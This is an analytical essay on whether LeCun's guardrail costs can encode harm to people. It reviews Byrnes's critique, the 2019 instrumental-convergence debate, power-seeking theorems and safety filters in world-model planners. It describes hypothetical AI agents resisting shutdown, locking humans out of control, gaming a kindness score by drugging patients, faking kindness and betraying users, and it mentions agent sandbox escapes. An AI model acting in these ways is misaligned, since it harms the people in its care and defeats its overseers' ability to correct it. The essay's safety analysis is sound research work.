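Better predictions would not make up for missing costs. Even if the robot predicts perfectly that its shortest route will wake every patient on the ward at three in the morning, it has no reason to avoid that route unless a cost covers waking patients. A language model asked to plan the route might well avoid the ward at night, because people do. LeCun's agent takes such things into account only if its costs cover them, and the less physical ones, such as a patient's dignity, are much harder to write down than a minimum distance.

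## Whether guardrail costs can capture harm to people

For LeCun's guardrails to protect people, somebody has to turn each kind of harm into a number that a computer can calculate.

Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI models "maternal instincts" so that they would not threaten people (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn in August 2025 that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails" (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*). His examples of guardrails included submission to humans, empathy and many simple rules such as "Don't run people over" (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

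### From force sensors to empathy

The easiest guardrails to compute are limits on sensor readings. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests costs for external force overloads, dangerous heat and excessive power consumption. For the arm of a hospital robot, a force limit might be

G = max(0, F − 50)²

where F is the predicted contact force in newtons. The cost is zero up to 50 newtons and rises steeply after that, and an engineer can check it with a force gauge.

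Most of the readings LeCun lists would protect the robot, and people only incidentally. Even contact force is a poor measure of injury. A push of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, does no harm if a padded gripper spreads it over ten square centimetres. The same push applied through one centimetre of a knife edge that is a tenth of a millimetre wide produces a thousand times the pressure.

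To follow a rule about knives, an agent therefore has to recognise a situation. LeCun's example is "Don't swing your arm around when people are nearby", especially when the arm is holding a kitchen knife. To compute a cost for this, the agent needs one network that detects people and another that detects blades, plus estimates of the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person. The networks will sometimes be wrong, but people agree about whether a picture contains a knife, so engineers can measure the error rate and reduce it. Exceptions are harder to handle, because a kitchen robot has to hand knives to the cook and a surgical robot has to cut people.

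No sensor or detector corresponds directly to empathy or submission. A network might learn to recognise the human pain that LeCun wants the agent to find unpleasant, but pain is not the same as harm. A physiotherapist hurts patients to help them, and carbon monoxide can kill people painlessly. Submission needs a rule about whom to obey. If a nurse tells the robot to give a patient his tablets and he refuses them, the robot has to disobey either the nurse or the patient.

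In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun described his architecture as "safe by construction". But he added that designing or training the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it is feasible. At best, then, the architecture ensures that the agent obeys its guardrails, and someone still has to write guardrails that describe harm correctly.

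### Why an agent might resist control

Steven Byrnes thinks this missing part is most of the problem. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever its goal, an agent that plans well usually has reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and stop people from changing that goal.
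2. LeCun proposes to build in drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which give the agent reasons of this kind.
3. The agent will therefore tend to resist human control unless other drives outweigh these reasons.
4. LeCun's social drives are the obvious candidates, but somebody has to write them as code, and nobody knows how.
5. A network trained to score situations for kindness would make errors, and a capable agent would search for situations that it wrongly scores well.
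6. The agent would probably end up with strange motives, which would be more likely to add to its reasons for resisting control than to reduce them.

If a robot that avoids hunger predicts that people may not want to recharge it, it has a reason to flatter them or, more effectively, to find a way to recharge without permission. Similarly, a robot that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might cause it.

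Byrnes argues that neither leaving out these drives nor treating robots well is an easy answer. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it the same reasons to seek control. Humans who feel hunger and pain often make good colleagues when treated well, but they also have built-in motives for kindness and friendship. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind.

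### The 2019 debate

The first step of the argument is instrumental convergence, which LeCun has disputed for years. In a 2019 Scientific American opinion piece, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio debated the point with them on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the conversation.

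Russell described his coffee robot as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

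LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. He said that cars without brakes would kill people, but that manufacturers fit brakes. The table extends the example with a safeguard and a plan that the safeguard's author did not think of.

| What the robot does | No safeguard | Cost of 0.05 for switching off the human |
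|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the human | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Locks the human out of the kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a small safeguard removes the reason to press the button, as LeCun says, but the robot still does best by making sure that nobody can switch it off. Zador said in the robot's defence that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch and would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective.

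LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This argument works for a single errand but is weaker for the drives in his later paper, because a battery keeps running down and the agent is supposed to minimise its discomfort over the long run. According to a Vanity Fair article quoted in the 2019 debate, he had once told the BBC that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger.

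He offered orangutans as evidence that instrumental goals are weak compared with hardwired ones. Orangutans are intelligent but solitary, and they don't try to dominate, which is good evidence that intelligence can exist without a desire for power. But a solitary ape has little to gain from controlling other apes, whereas Russell's robot has something to gain from controlling its off switch.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

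In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced this argument over examples with the mathematical question of how many possible reward functions, in a given environment, would lead the best policy to seek power.

Suppose a robot can end up switched off for good, or parked for good in the pharmacy, the ward or the corridor. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, and being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time does best to avoid being switched off. With 99 parking places instead of three, staying on is best in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

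The paper defines "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each option.

Power, in turn, is the ability to achieve many different goals. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in the state or move permanently to one other, the state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

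Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open when one choice's options include a copy of the other's. They also prove that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying straight away, because staying alive leaves thousands of possible states instead of one. This is true even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's own score.

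These results assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the environment's full state, and that its policy is optimal. Learned policies rarely are optimal in complicated environments. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about the indefinite future. If the robot cared only about its next state, and every state's reward were drawn at random in the same way, shutdown would be as likely as any other single state to be the best one. LeCun's robot might plan only half a minute ahead, which would help, but its critic estimates costs beyond that.

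The biggest limitation of counting shuffled rewards is that it treats the reward a careful designer would choose as no more likely than a random one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would take power from others.

The theorems count against the idea that a machine will resist shutdown only if somebody gives it a survival instinct. But LeCun could accept them and reply that competent designers will choose from the minority of costs that are safe. Turner later wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air", and that the two sides should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal. For LeCun's agents, that likelihood depends on which costs their designers can write down.

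### A score for kindness

LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guessed how an engineer might build them. In his reconstruction, a robot records video while it operates freely. Paid workers then rate each frame out of ten on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether a human is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. An engineer combines the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it, and trains a network to predict the score of any new frame. The engineer then freezes the network and installs it in the intrinsic cost.

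Suppose the robot straps people into beds and puts them on morphine and heroin drips. They become so delirious that they keep thanking it for leaving the drips on. The table compares Byrnes's ratings for this scene with made-up ratings for a well-run ward. The score is the average of the first four ratings minus the pain rating.

| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
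| Good care on an ordinary ward | 7 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Patients strapped down and drugged | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary ward cannot score as well, because real patients sleep, complain and sometimes find their treatment painful. Every rating in the second row is accurate, so better workers or more video would not help. The engineer asked the wrong questions. She could also ask whether the patients had agreed to this, but nobody can tell from a single frame of video.

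Byrnes thinks some failure of this kind is pretty likely, though he doesn't claim the robot would necessarily start buying heroin. LeCun's agent may be especially vulnerable to it, because its planner applies the frozen score directly to the states it predicts. If the search reaches the drugged ward and the world model correctly predicts the smiles and thanks, the plan will get an excellent score.

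The network can also make mistakes about its inputs. In another of his examples, the robot finds that films of happy people score well, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the settings, it discovers that an odd texture raises the score sharply. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they have not found a reliable way to make networks immune to them. The danger arises when somebody wants to switch off the film, because the robot then has a reason to stop them.

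As with the hospital robot's shortcuts, the planner can find such errors just by searching for low costs. An engineer who noticed this with the knife detector could compare its output with the actual positions of the knives, but there is no similar check for kindness.

Bengio gave LeCun a related warning in the 2019 debate. LeCun had suggested that AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, much as a discriminator does in a generative adversarial network. There, a generator learns to make images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, while the discriminator keeps learning to detect the fakes. Bengio replied that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work, because the generator settles on a single kind of output. LeCun's intrinsic cost is also fixed while the agent optimises against it.

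### A frozen score and a changing world model

One reader objected that the score would be based on the internal variables that perception and the world model use to describe a situation, not on raw video. This should make the film trick harder, since a good description would record that the happy people are on a screen.

Byrnes accepts that such errors might become less bad, though he sees no reason for them to disappear. But the labelling could become much harder, because the workers would have to judge a list of numbers that partly reflects how the agent is thinking about the scene. If somebody feels physically well but is psychologically distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the agent is attending to, and the workers can't easily tell.

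He also asked how a frozen cost could read variables that keep changing as the world model learns. The drift in meaning described earlier is hard to prevent because ordinary training doesn't penalise it. Suppose the agent describes a situation by a list of numbers s, where the first number represents a patient's distress and the second the brightness of the room. A guardrail computes a weighted sum, w · s, with all its weight on the first number. Further training could replace s with As, where A is the matrix that swaps the two numbers. If the predictor changes to match, its predictions remain exactly as accurate. But the frozen guardrail now computes w · (As), so it penalises brightness instead of distress.

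Real drift would probably be more gradual and harder to notice. An engineer could retrain the guardrail whenever the world model changed, but the guardrail would then no longer be immutable, and each new version would need new labels.

### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, thinks LeCun's design could perhaps be aligned if its designers changed it. In the discussion below the essay, he argues that immutability is a matter of degree. Engineers could let the intrinsic cost learn very slowly, changing it only between versions of the AI and after careful review. They could slow the world model's most abstract levels in the same way, so that the guardrails, the critics and the people supervising them have time to keep up. He suggests these levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time, because people in general need about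 that long to adjust to a new kind of mind. Separate networks could also translate the agent's internal states into readable text.

This would deal with the swapped variables, but a robot whose abstract understanding had not been updated for five years might cope badly with a new disease or a reorganised hospital. Its maker would also be under pressure from competitors that updated their robots' understanding every few months.

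Leventov would also add an "altruism controller", which records how much of a plan's cost normally comes from social terms and how much from things like energy and resources. Saving energy may reasonably matter most when a robot opens a cupboard, but people's happiness should matter most when it plans its day. If social terms usually make up 80 per cent of the cost of a day's plan but only 10 per cent of the cost of a new one, the controller would flag the new plan and either make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure the module that proposes actions.

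Such a controller might well catch a robot starting to hoard electricity. It would be much less likely to flag the drugged ward, because the social terms make that plan attractive.

Leventov's remaining suggestion is to train a set of critics to check plans against human standards in ethics, psychology and science. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion mattered. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that the whole approach would need an enormous amount of new science. He also doubts that complete submission is a good goal, since it could make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands.

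### Why a patch leaves a substitute

An engineer who saw the drugged patients would forbid the drips. Byrnes doesn't expect such fixes to be straightforward, even for a team that can reproduce the failure on its own computers. The scores below are also invented.

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Strap patients down with heroin drips | 10 |
| Strap patients down with laughing gas | 9.6 |
| Discharge everyone who isn't smiling | 8.5 |
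| Fill the beds with cheerful actors | 8 |
| Look after the patients | 2.75 |

If the engineer forbids heroin, the planner chooses laughing gas. The score depends on smiles and thanks, and there are many ways to produce those, so most of the alternatives score almost as well as heroin. Looking after the patients becomes the best plan only when the engineer's rules exclude every plan that scores higher. Anyone patching the fitness agent's step counter would have the same problem.

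Some patches cover much more than others. A rule against restraining anyone without a doctor's order would block both of the first two plans. Physical limits can block whole families of plans without having to detect any of them. For example, a robot with no access to the drug cupboard can't set up any drip. LeCun's low-level guardrails are closer to this type, and they would probably make his robots much safer in ordinary use. They would do less to limit an agent that could hire people or order supplies online, because it would have many more ways round each rule.

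### Laws, testing and AI police

LeCun doesn't expect designers to get guardrails right the first time. In the 2019 debate he compared guardrails to laws. Societies teach children how to behave, and they use laws to restrain adults and even corporations and governments, which he regards as superhuman entities. Nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so people change the rules when problems appear. He argued that machines should be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

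LeCun gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example supported his own argument, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. He added that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten the climate, yet they had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. LeCun conceded that control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI.

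Bengio accepted much of the comparison between AI guardrails and laws but worried about its implications. He said that badly designed rules did limited, local damage when agents were weak, but that more powerful and intelligent agents can exploit the gaps more easily, do more damage, and leave people less time to react. This seems a better objection than denying that guardrails resemble laws, because it explains why a method that has worked for millennia might stop working.

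LeCun said in 2019 that objectives "must be updatable", but his 2022 paper says that the intrinsic cost must not be open to external modification. These claims are compatible if only the manufacturer can change the cost, by replacing the agent with a new version. In that case, though, his answer to Byrnes depends on the agent letting the manufacturer replace it, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to resist that.

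LeCun also compared AI with aviation, saying in the interview on Digital Watch that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate aviation very heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because they pose little risk of major harm.

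The figure is a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet. Airliners became reliable through decades of gradual refinement, and LeCun noted in 2019 that early ones lost their wings. The same process should work well for the knife rule, since it is obvious when a robot has cut someone and one accident is limited in scale. It should work less well for empathy, because a ward full of contented patients looks like a success even if whatever made them contented is harmful.

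If safeguards failed, LeCun would rely on other AIs to stop the rogue one. He argued in 2019 that an AI built only for this purpose would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared these defenders to police whose jurisdiction covers only AI systems. A police machine could watch for obvious signs, such as an AI copying itself without permission, without needing a complete account of human welfare. But it could miss subtler harm. If it judged the drugged ward by its smiles, for example, it would leave the robot alone. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the defenders would bring weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

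LeCun has kept to this engineering view in 2026. In June he told a Paris audience that AMI Labs' systems could anticipate the outcomes of their own actions and perhaps reach human intelligence, though not next year (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). AMI Labs has also promised safety guardrails, but neither that promise nor LeCun's forecast includes a method for computing empathy or submission.

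In October he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and he blamed that for this year's escapes by AI agents. He may be right about the labs, but he plans to refine his own guardrails by trial and error in sandboxes. AMI Labs will therefore need sandboxes that can hold agents designed to plan better than the ones that escaped.

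## Safety costs in working world-model planners

Several groups have built robots that plan in a learned world model. The planner in one paper, which LeCun co-wrote while he was at Meta, has a task cost but no guardrails. Other groups have since added safety limits to similar planners and measured how often the limits held.

### V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. This taught the network how things move but nothing about the effects of a robot's actions. They then froze the part that turns images into representations and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's recorded movements. The clips carried no rewards or task descriptions and included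 both failures and successes. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of what the camera will see after a given action.

To set a task, a person gives the robot a picture of the finished result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

z represents the current camera image, s is the position of the arm and gripper, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and z_g represents the goal image. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If the prediction were (2, 5, 1) and the goal (2, 3, 2), the cost would be 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. In the robot tests, the planner looked only one action ahead. It sampled 800 actions, kept the best, sampled again around those, and did this ten times, which took 16 seconds per action.

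Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
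| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the planner. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures as subgoals, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the planner switched between them at fixed times. In LeCun's design, the configurator would have to find such subgoals itself. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

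The formula has no guardrail term. A movement that takes the gripper past somebody's face gets no extra penalty if the arm ends up in the right place. The closest thing to a safety limit is a cap of about 13 centimetres on each movement, which the researchers imposed because the model had seen few larger movements in training. The cap would make a collision less violent, but it restricts the robot's commands regardless of their predicted consequences.

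Distance to a goal picture may also be a poor guide to danger. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) examines planners that choose actions by this kind of distance and finds that their representations mix tipped cups with upright ones. With goals forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52 per cent of trials in a cup task and in 41 to 76 per cent in a task called Cliff. The paper also tests how well LeWorldModel, a newer JEPA model that LeCun co-wrote in 2026, recognises danger. Its chance of ranking a dangerous state above a safe one was between 0.39 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

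Some new planners still rely on this distance. The planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) compares imagined states only with the representation of a goal. A planner like this needs a separate signal if it has to avoid tipping the cup.

### Limiting the average cost

Reinforcement learning researchers usually add such a signal by setting a constrained decision problem. The agent receives a reward for the task and, separately, a cost for each safety violation. Cost here is a second quantity and not the reward with its sign reversed. The problem is to

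maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R(π) is the total reward that the policy π can expect, J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, and b is the limit.

The limit b applies to the expected cost, which is an average. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and b is 2 per trip. A delivery robot would stay within the limit if it bumped into two people on every trip, or if it made 99 trips without a collision and hit people 200 times on the hundredth. A hospital would accept neither, so the designer has to set b close to zero, which turns out to be difficult.

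Most methods use the Lagrangian method that LeCun mentions for planning, with an adjustable weight λ on the cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − b )

Here training adjusts λ according to the average cost over many episodes, not the predicted cost of a single plan.

The earlier *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined this method with a world model that predicts rewards and costs as well as images. One version plans at run time. It samples about 500 sequences of actions, each 15 steps long, excludes those whose predicted cost is over the limit, and refines the remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward. If too few sequences pass, it ranks all of them by lowest cost instead, so it always has an action to take.

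Huang and colleagues generally set the cost limit at 2 in tasks with camera images. Their cost model mistakenly predicts a small cost even when the robot is completely safe, so with a limit of zero the planner might reject every plan.

SafeDreamer's main tests were in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach a target, push a box or press a button while avoiding obstacles. SafeDreamer earned similar rewards to LAMBDA, an older world-model method that also uses a Lagrangian, with 94.3 per cent less safety cost. Baselines without a world model, such as constrained policy optimization, could reduce safety cost but earned little reward. The table gives results from three further simulators.

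| Simulator | What costs 1 per step | SafeDreamer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Colliding or leaving the road | Arrives in 100% of tests, cost 2.2 | PPO with reward shaping: arrives in 72%, cost 14.1 |
| Car-Racing | A skidding wheel | Reward 763, cost 0.04 | DreamerV3: reward 775, cost 580 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting a barrier or fence | Reward 25.3, cost 0.43 | DreamerV3: reward 32.2, cost 56.4 |

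DreamerV3, the algorithm that SafeDreamer extends, has no safety limit, so its high costs are unsurprising. It is more useful as a baseline for measuring how much reward SafeDreamer gives up for safety, which was less than 2 per cent in Car-Racing and about 21 per cent in FormulaOne. The MetaDrive result is less impressive than it looks from the arrival rate alone. The car was trained on the same road used for its ten tests, with only the vehicles' positions changed, and it still incurred an average cost of 2.2 per trip.

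The 94.3 per cent figure and all the SafeDreamer figures in the table come from a second version, which doesn't plan at run time. It trains a policy inside the world model and then acts directly from that policy, as LeCun's Mode-1 does. The strongest results are therefore evidence that training inside a world model can produce safe behaviour, and only weaker evidence about checking plans before acting. However, the version that plans at run time earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles.

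### Overriding an action before it fails

A simulator can easily count collisions, but some failures are hard to define by formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a classifier to recognise failure from the world model's internal representation, or latent state. The classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if sweets have already spilled.

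By then it is too late to act, so they also trained a value function to detect spills that the robot can no longer prevent. Without the averaging and discounting used in training, it is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. Suppose the robot has just jerked the bag up by its closed end. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 0.6, but even the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.3. V is then −0.3, which means that a spill is coming whatever the robot does. In a simulated task with toy blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

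Before each action, the filter uses the world model to predict the next state and allows the action if that state's V is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise, a separate safety policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, takes over.

The filter can check actions proposed by any source. In one experiment, a person steered the arm while the filter checked the commands 15 times a second. The filter overrode the operator's command when they pulled the bag up sharply by the closed end, but allowed them to lift it by the open end, which was safe. A similar filter could check the habitual actions of LeCun's agent, which otherwise bypass its guardrails, and at this speed the checks need not slow the robot much. But the filter also overrode a person, so a designer who wanted LeCun's guardrail of submission as well would have to decide which takes priority.

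In the block task, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Nakamura and colleagues trained the robot's ordinary policy with a penalty for toppled blocks, but it still toppled them in 36 per cent of 50 trials. With the filter, this fell to 20 per cent. They also tried a filter that estimates the risk of a violation and rejects actions whose risk is above a chosen level. With a loose setting, it allowed violations in 28 per cent of trials. A strict setting reduced this only to 22 per cent and left 70 per cent of the tasks unfinished.

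For the Skittles test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy by demonstrating the task with a sealed bag, so that careless lifting had no consequences. With an open bag, this policy often spilled about 85 per cent of the contents. The filter made spills rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them. It reduced the number of runs in which even one sweet fell by 63.6 per cent, and in all but one of the remaining spills the robot lost less than 5 per cent of the bag. The filter hardly affected a policy that was already careful.

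The filter's reliability also depends on the accuracy of its world model. The researchers trained one model of a simulated car on data in which the car never turned right. The filter then classed a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle. This error made the filter too cautious, but a model trained on data without any bag spills might well cause it to class unsafe states as safe.

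*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this with a second trigger. The safety policy takes over if the value is low or if the world model's prediction of what the action will do is too uncertain.

### Adding a margin for error

Two groups in 2026 went further and calculated how wrong the predictions were likely to be. Both built on LeWorldModel and used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a safety margin based on past errors.

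Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, applied it to parking a car, and a tractor with a trailer, from overhead images. They set the margin as follows:

1. They took 1,000 recorded drives that the model had not trained on and predicted each one.
2. They divided each prediction error by the largest error in the training data for the same number of steps ahead.
3. They kept the largest of these ratios from each drive.
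4. They sorted the 1,000 ratios and took the 951st smallest, which gives at least 95 per cent coverage.

If that ratio is 0.8 and the largest training error two seconds ahead was 50 centimetres, the margin at two seconds is 40 centimetres. The planner then treats the predicted path as a tube of possible positions, all of which must be clear of obstacles. A small uncertainty about the trailer's angle makes the tube much wider, even when the predicted path is nearly straight.

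The vehicle must also be able to stop safely. The planner checks whether the vehicle could take the first step of a plan and then brake, then whether it could take the first two steps and brake, and so on. When a check fails, the planner uses the last braking plan that passed.

Kim and colleagues compared this with a planner that adds a large penalty whenever it predicts a collision, which is closer to the guardrail costs in LeCun's diagrams. They ran 96 trials in each setting and counted a trial as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed.

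| Setting | Penalty: parked safely | Penalty: unsafe | Full shield: parked safely | Full shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, photorealistic images | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

Besides the penalty, that planner also used a cruder prediction of how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle. A further test isolates the effect of the margin better. When the researchers kept the shield but removed the tube, unsafe trials returned in the first two settings, and fewer vehicles parked successfully in all three. In these tests, allowing for error made the planner both safer and better at parking.

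No failures in 288 trials is a strong result, though a planner with a 1 per cent failure rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. The 95 per cent guarantee covers a plan carried out without replanning, whereas the tests replanned after every step. It applies to the vehicle's position every fifth of a second but not in between, and only if the new drive resembles the recorded ones. It also assumes that the network has found every obstacle and that none of them move, so it would not apply in a busy hospital corridor.

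In *Pixels to Proofs*, the other group (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to detect violations, much as Nakamura and colleagues did, then added margins for errors in both the classifier and the world model. Their planner must also stay in states similar to those in its data. They tested it on three simulated tasks, in which an arm had to keep one joint within a range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

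The planner respected the limit in every trial with the joint and the rope, and in 94 per cent of trials with the cube. Without the margins, the figures were 100 per cent for the joint, 69 per cent for the rope and 31 per cent for the cube. A latent safety filter of Nakamura's type respected the limit in 100 per cent of trials with the joint, 37 per cent with the rope and none with the cube. Nath and colleagues ran the filter themselves, as a rival to their own method, and its designers might have got better results. Even so, the spread from 0 to 100 per cent suggests that a filter's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The group also used the planner to move a real rope with real robot arms, but without safety limits.

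Another approach is to limit how fast errors grow. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) limits how strongly the world model can respond to a small change in its input, so an error can grow by no more than a fixed factor at each predicted step. With a factor of 1.05, an error would grow to at most 2.7 times its original size over 20 steps.

### Who decided what was unsafe

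All these limits depend on somebody's definition of "unsafe" and on examples labelled with it.

| Planner | Definition of "unsafe" | Source of the labels | Test conditions | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Collisions, skids, leaving the road | The simulator, at every one of 0.2 to 4 million training steps | Same road in MetaDrive, a new track each time in Car-Racing | On average, at best |
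| Nakamura and colleagues, blocks | A red block has fallen | The simulator, from the block's angle | New block positions | No, broken in 20% of trials |
| Nakamura and colleagues, Skittles | Any sweet outside the bag | The researchers, by hand, in images from 1,300 recordings | Also tried with new bag colours and backgrounds | No, but spills were fewer and smaller |
| Nath and colleagues | Joint angle, gripper height, contact with an obstacle | The simulator, in equal numbers of safe and unsafe images | New starting points and goals | In 94 to 100% of trials |
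| Kim and colleagues | Collision, leaving the area, jackknifing | The simulator, in about 12,400 to 13,000 drives per setting | New goals and parking layouts | In all 288 trials |

Most of the tests changed the starting positions or layout but kept the same kind of scene. The new bags and backgrounds went a little further, but they changed how the scene looked, not how a bag can spill. None of the tests exposed a planner to a kind of danger its labels did not cover.

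In every case the researchers chose a definition that describes a physical event. None of these planners has a guardrail about a person's interests, such as whether a patient has agreed to be moved or minds being watched. The Skittles filter comes closest, because a spill matters only if somebody minds the mess, and the robot learned to avoid it without anyone writing a formula for it. The same method could probably teach a robot to recognise other visible harms, such as a patient lying on the floor, but using it for consent would be much harder.

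The labels would also be harder to get. A simulator can easily produce thousands of crashes, and Nakamura and colleagues could record 150 demonstrations in which the robot spilled the sweets. Nobody could ethically collect examples of harm to patients this way. A hospital robot's designers would have to use records of past accidents, or simulate the patients and decide for themselves what the simulated patients would object to.

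## Whether an agent without human data would be indifferent to people

The planners in those tests avoided the dangers that their labels covered and took no account of anything else. Byrnes expects much more capable agents to treat people in the same way. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he predicts that the agents Silver and Sutton describe would cooperate with people while it served their own ends, and betray them as soon as it didn't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

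1. Pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into a language model's own behaviour.
2. A reinforcement learner that watches people only learns facts about them.
3. It will care about people only if its reward makes it care.
4. Nobody knows how to write a reward that does this.
5. So a powerful agent trained this way will be indifferent to people, however kind it seems.

Byrnes adds that such an agent would almost certainly be faking its kindness while it looked for chances to turn on its users. Indifference alone would not make it do this. The agent would also need something to gain from betrayal, which instrumental convergence supplies, and enough foresight to see that open hostility would get it switched off.

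### The ice-cream queue

Suppose you see a man stand in a queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream, and nobody objects. You now know what would happen if you joined the queue, but this gives you a reason to join only if you already like ice cream. Byrnes describes everything you have learned here as "is" rather than "ought".

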